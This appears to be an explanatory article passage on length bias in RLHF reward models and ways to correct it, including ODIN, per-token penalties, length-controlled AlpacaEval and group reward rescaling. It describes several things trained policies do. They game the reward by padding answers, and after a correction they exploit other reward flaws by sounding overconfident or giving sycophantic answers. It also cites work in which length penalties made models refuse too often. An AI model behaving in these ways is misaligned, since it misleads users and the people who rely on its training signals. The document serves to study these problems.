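One approach gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trains their sum to fit people's comparisons of responses. Extra terms in the loss push the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and discourage the quality output from doing so. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output.

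In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly gave the long answer B one point more than the equally correct short answer A. Ideally, ODIN's length output would account for that point, leaving A and B with equal quality scores. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's answers would then average about 97 tokens instead of 134.

ODIN's quality output had almost no correlation with length on new comparisons, and its policies scored higher than ordinary policies whose answers were equally long. In a later test by Bu and colleagues, ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected one and lost 31%, although its answers were shorter. Kim and colleagues also tested ODIN later and got a lower win rate with it than without it. But their ODIN policy did worse than even the instruction-tuned model it started from, so that run may have failed.

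ODIN treats any link between length and quality as a mistake, which is wrong for prompts that call for a long answer. Bu and colleagues therefore add back some of the length output, weighted according to the prompt. Their policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261.

A developer can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve that predicts reward from response length, then subtract the curve's value from each response's score.

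### Charging for each token

Park and colleagues correct for length in the training objective by subtracting a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for each of an answer's $|y|$ tokens, whether the token is useful or padding. The optimal policy is the usual one, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. Answers A, B and C in the example have 50, 200 and 30 tokens, so $\alpha = 0.01$ changes their rewards from 1, 2 and 0 to 0.5, 0 and −0.3. At $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 73% of the time, B 22% and C 5%. The average answer falls from 134 tokens to 82, below the reference model's 93. But C, the evasive answer, is about twice as common as it was without the penalty, because it is the shortest.

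Repeating the derivation of DPO with this objective gives a loss with one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Suppose the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and $\alpha = 0.01$. The extra term is 1, so at the start of training the loss is the same as if the model already predicted the preference with 73% confidence, and the update is fairly weak. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −1 and the update is 2.7 times as strong. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

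On Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, the penalty brought answer lengths close to the instruction-tuned model's. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but Park and colleagues consider neither change statistically significant. The benefit is clearer when comparing answers of similar length. With a low $\beta$ and the length penalty, answers were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but the win rate was nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. The penalty seems to have let the policy move further from the reference model without making its answers much longer.

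Lamparth and colleagues are less positive about the results on summaries. At $\beta = 0.05$, they estimate that the win rate fell by about 11 points, from 56% to 45%, and that this drop is significant. Much of the length bias also remained. In 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implied reward for the policies' own answers.

Another version of DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens. In the earlier calculation, each additional token raised the log-ratio by 0.005, so a 400-token difference was worth 2. Dividing by length would give both answers about 0.005. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses this loss for a small OLMo 2 model, on the grounds that it works better than the original and reduces length bias. Dividing by length may not be enough by itself, since Lambert's Tülu 3 example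 nearly doubled in length under a version of DPO that controls for length.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of answer length on the probabilities used in the loss. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, applying this correction only to the preferred answers cut the average AlpacaEval 2 answer from 393 tokens to 352 and raised the score from 40.2 to 43.4. Applying it only to the rejected answers gave an average of 351 tokens and a score of 42.2. Correcting both worked better than correcting either alone.

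### Correcting the score

A judge that favours long answers makes it hard to tell whether any of these methods works. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which GPT-4 was the judge and the models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the regression predicts the probability that a model's answer beats the baseline's from the model's quality $q$ and the difference in length $\Delta$:

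$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,\Delta)$$

The corrected win rate is $\sigma(q)$, the predicted win rate when both answers are the same length. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, its answers are typically one unit longer than the baseline's, and $b$ is 0.4. Since $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.6, the extra length accounts for the whole advantage, and the corrected win rate is about 50%. The full version also allows for the difficulty of each prompt.

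Correcting for length changes rankings. On AlpacaEval, Park and colleagues found that the best open models matched strong closed ones on the ordinary win rate but fell well behind after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result for Arena, where controlling for length substantially reordered a ranking based on people's votes.

The correction is incomplete, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The regression also doesn't separate the judge's preference for length from its preference for the additional content, so it may score a longer answer lower than it deserves.

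### Rescaling the reward

Most length penalties in reinforcement learning subtract from the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that this lets a policy increase its reward by writing less, even if its answers get no better.

Suppose all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong and get a reward of 0. Subtracting a small penalty for each token gives the shorter answers higher rewards than the longer ones. GRPO turns even tiny reward differences into full-sized advantages, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every penalty strength they tried.

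Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies instead. If an answer has reward $R$ and length $\ell$, and the answers in its group have average length $\bar\ell$, the new reward is:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.33$ for maths and code. With this setting, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so shortening it doesn't raise its reward. Comparing each answer's length with that of its own group, instead of a fixed limit, allows longer answers to harder problems.

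If $\alpha$ is too large, training can discourage good answers. Li and colleagues therefore chose the largest $\alpha$ that almost never gave a negative advantage to an answer of average length with the highest reward in its group. They discarded groups in which every answer earned the highest reward, since only length would distinguish those answers.

For chat, a reward model scored each answer against a reference answer, and a sigmoid function converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The numbers in brackets in the table are average answer lengths in tokens. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled and the Arena-Hard scores are not.

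| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| | GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| | GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

On Arena-Hard, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. GRPO with rescaling raised the score to 92.8 and left the length almost unchanged. The main benefit of rescaling was therefore shorter answers, but if the judge favoured longer ones, the true difference in quality may be larger than 2.2 points.

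Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's uncorrected Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6. The two tests also use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference.

In the chat experiments, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00133, so doubling the length of an average answer lowers its reward by only about 0.13%. GRPO can magnify even this difference. Once most answers are much better than the reference answer, their rewards are close to 1, so length may determine which answers have a positive advantage. This would explain why answers grew longer early in training and then became shorter.

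Rescaling also worked with verifiable rewards. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way scored 60.1% on the AIME 2024 maths competition with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens when trained with ordinary GRPO. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, it used almost a third fewer tokens but scored slightly lower (41.6 against 42.4).

### When one bias replaces another

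The main objection to all these methods is that, after a correction, a policy may exploit some other flaw in the reward instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, reward models tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, and hedging makes an answer longer. "Canberra" is shorter and more confident than "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain", so a length penalty can make a model sound surer than it should.

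Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a learned reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tried three values of $\lambda$, with four random seeds for each, and tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and TriviaQA's open factual questions. On TriviaQA, the models also stated how likely their answers were to be right.

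| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the penalty at $\lambda = 8$, answers were 17% shorter, but TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy, as the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The penalty was responsible for this damage, since RLHF without it hardly changed accuracy or confidence. The damage did not show up on MMLU, perhaps because its answers are single letters.

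The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that confidence replaced length. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is 29% to 52%. The experiment used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

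A length penalty can have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with a similar penalty began refusing too often, much as the evasive answer became more common in the three-answer example.

Rewarding brevity could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty didn't make models significantly more likely to abandon a right answer when a user objected.

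### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by checking that its scores no longer correlate with length. But during training, the reward model scores the policy's own answers, in which length may correlate with different features than in the test set.

Suppose a reward includes $g$ points per unit of length, and a correction removes them. Let $f$ be any other feature of an answer, such as its confidence or its true quality. In a simplified case that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, with linear rewards and normally distributed features, the correction changes the policy's average $f$ by:

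$$\Delta f = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(f,\, \text{length})$$

If the reference model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, so the correction raises confidence. The correction lowers quality if the model's longer answers tend to be better, because length and quality then have a positive covariance.

A fixed set of answers from other models doesn't contain these covariances. Suppose $g$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and the covariance between length and quality is −0.5 for one reference model and 0.5 for another. The same correction then raises one policy's quality by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. Both cases use the same reward model and test answers, so every score calculated from them is the same.

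Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can in general distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every test answer. The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference model. If they do, a developer can reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training would do, but this works poorly when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

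Another way to test a length correction is to train policies with and without it and compare their answers. This directly measures whether quality improved and whether confidence, sycophancy or another feature shifted. But it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and can't rule out shifts in features that nobody measured.

Huang and colleagues' correction can weaken the correlation between reward and length across a fixed set of answers without weakening it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones that compete with each other, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the reward models switched from favouring longer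 answers to favouring shorter ones. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the accuracy of another reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, although most of the other changes were small.

A correction that Fein and colleagues developed did better. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state. This weakened the correlation among answers to the same prompt for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of them. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers.)

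### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, many of them aimed at length. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting the policy toward another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two the evidence comes from the reviewers' own tests. Twelve others reported better answers from the trained policy but measured too few other features to rule out such a shift. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy's answers.

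The finding is that measurements are missing, so many of the corrections may have worked. Even being among the five doesn't prove that a method fails in general. Park and colleagues' method is included because of its results on summaries at one value of $\beta$.

Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which was not in the review, provides part of the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because Li and colleagues compared the trained policies' own answers with those from ordinary GRPO. But their chat results cover only judged quality and length, not confidence, sycophancy or factual accuracy. Both chat models belong to the Qwen3 family, whereas Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two reference models of different origins. The maths results do measure correctness, but the program that checks the answers doesn't reward a confident tone, so the policies are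 less likely to substitute confidence for length there.

Rescaling may well be safer than the penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, which reduced the reward for every token regardless of how good the answer was. With rescaling, a short answer gains little if the reward model gives it a low score. But if the reward model overrates a confident wrong answer, rescaling will favour a brief version of it. Both groups used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so a natural next step would be to run the TriviaQA test on Li and colleagues' chat models, trained with and without rescaling.
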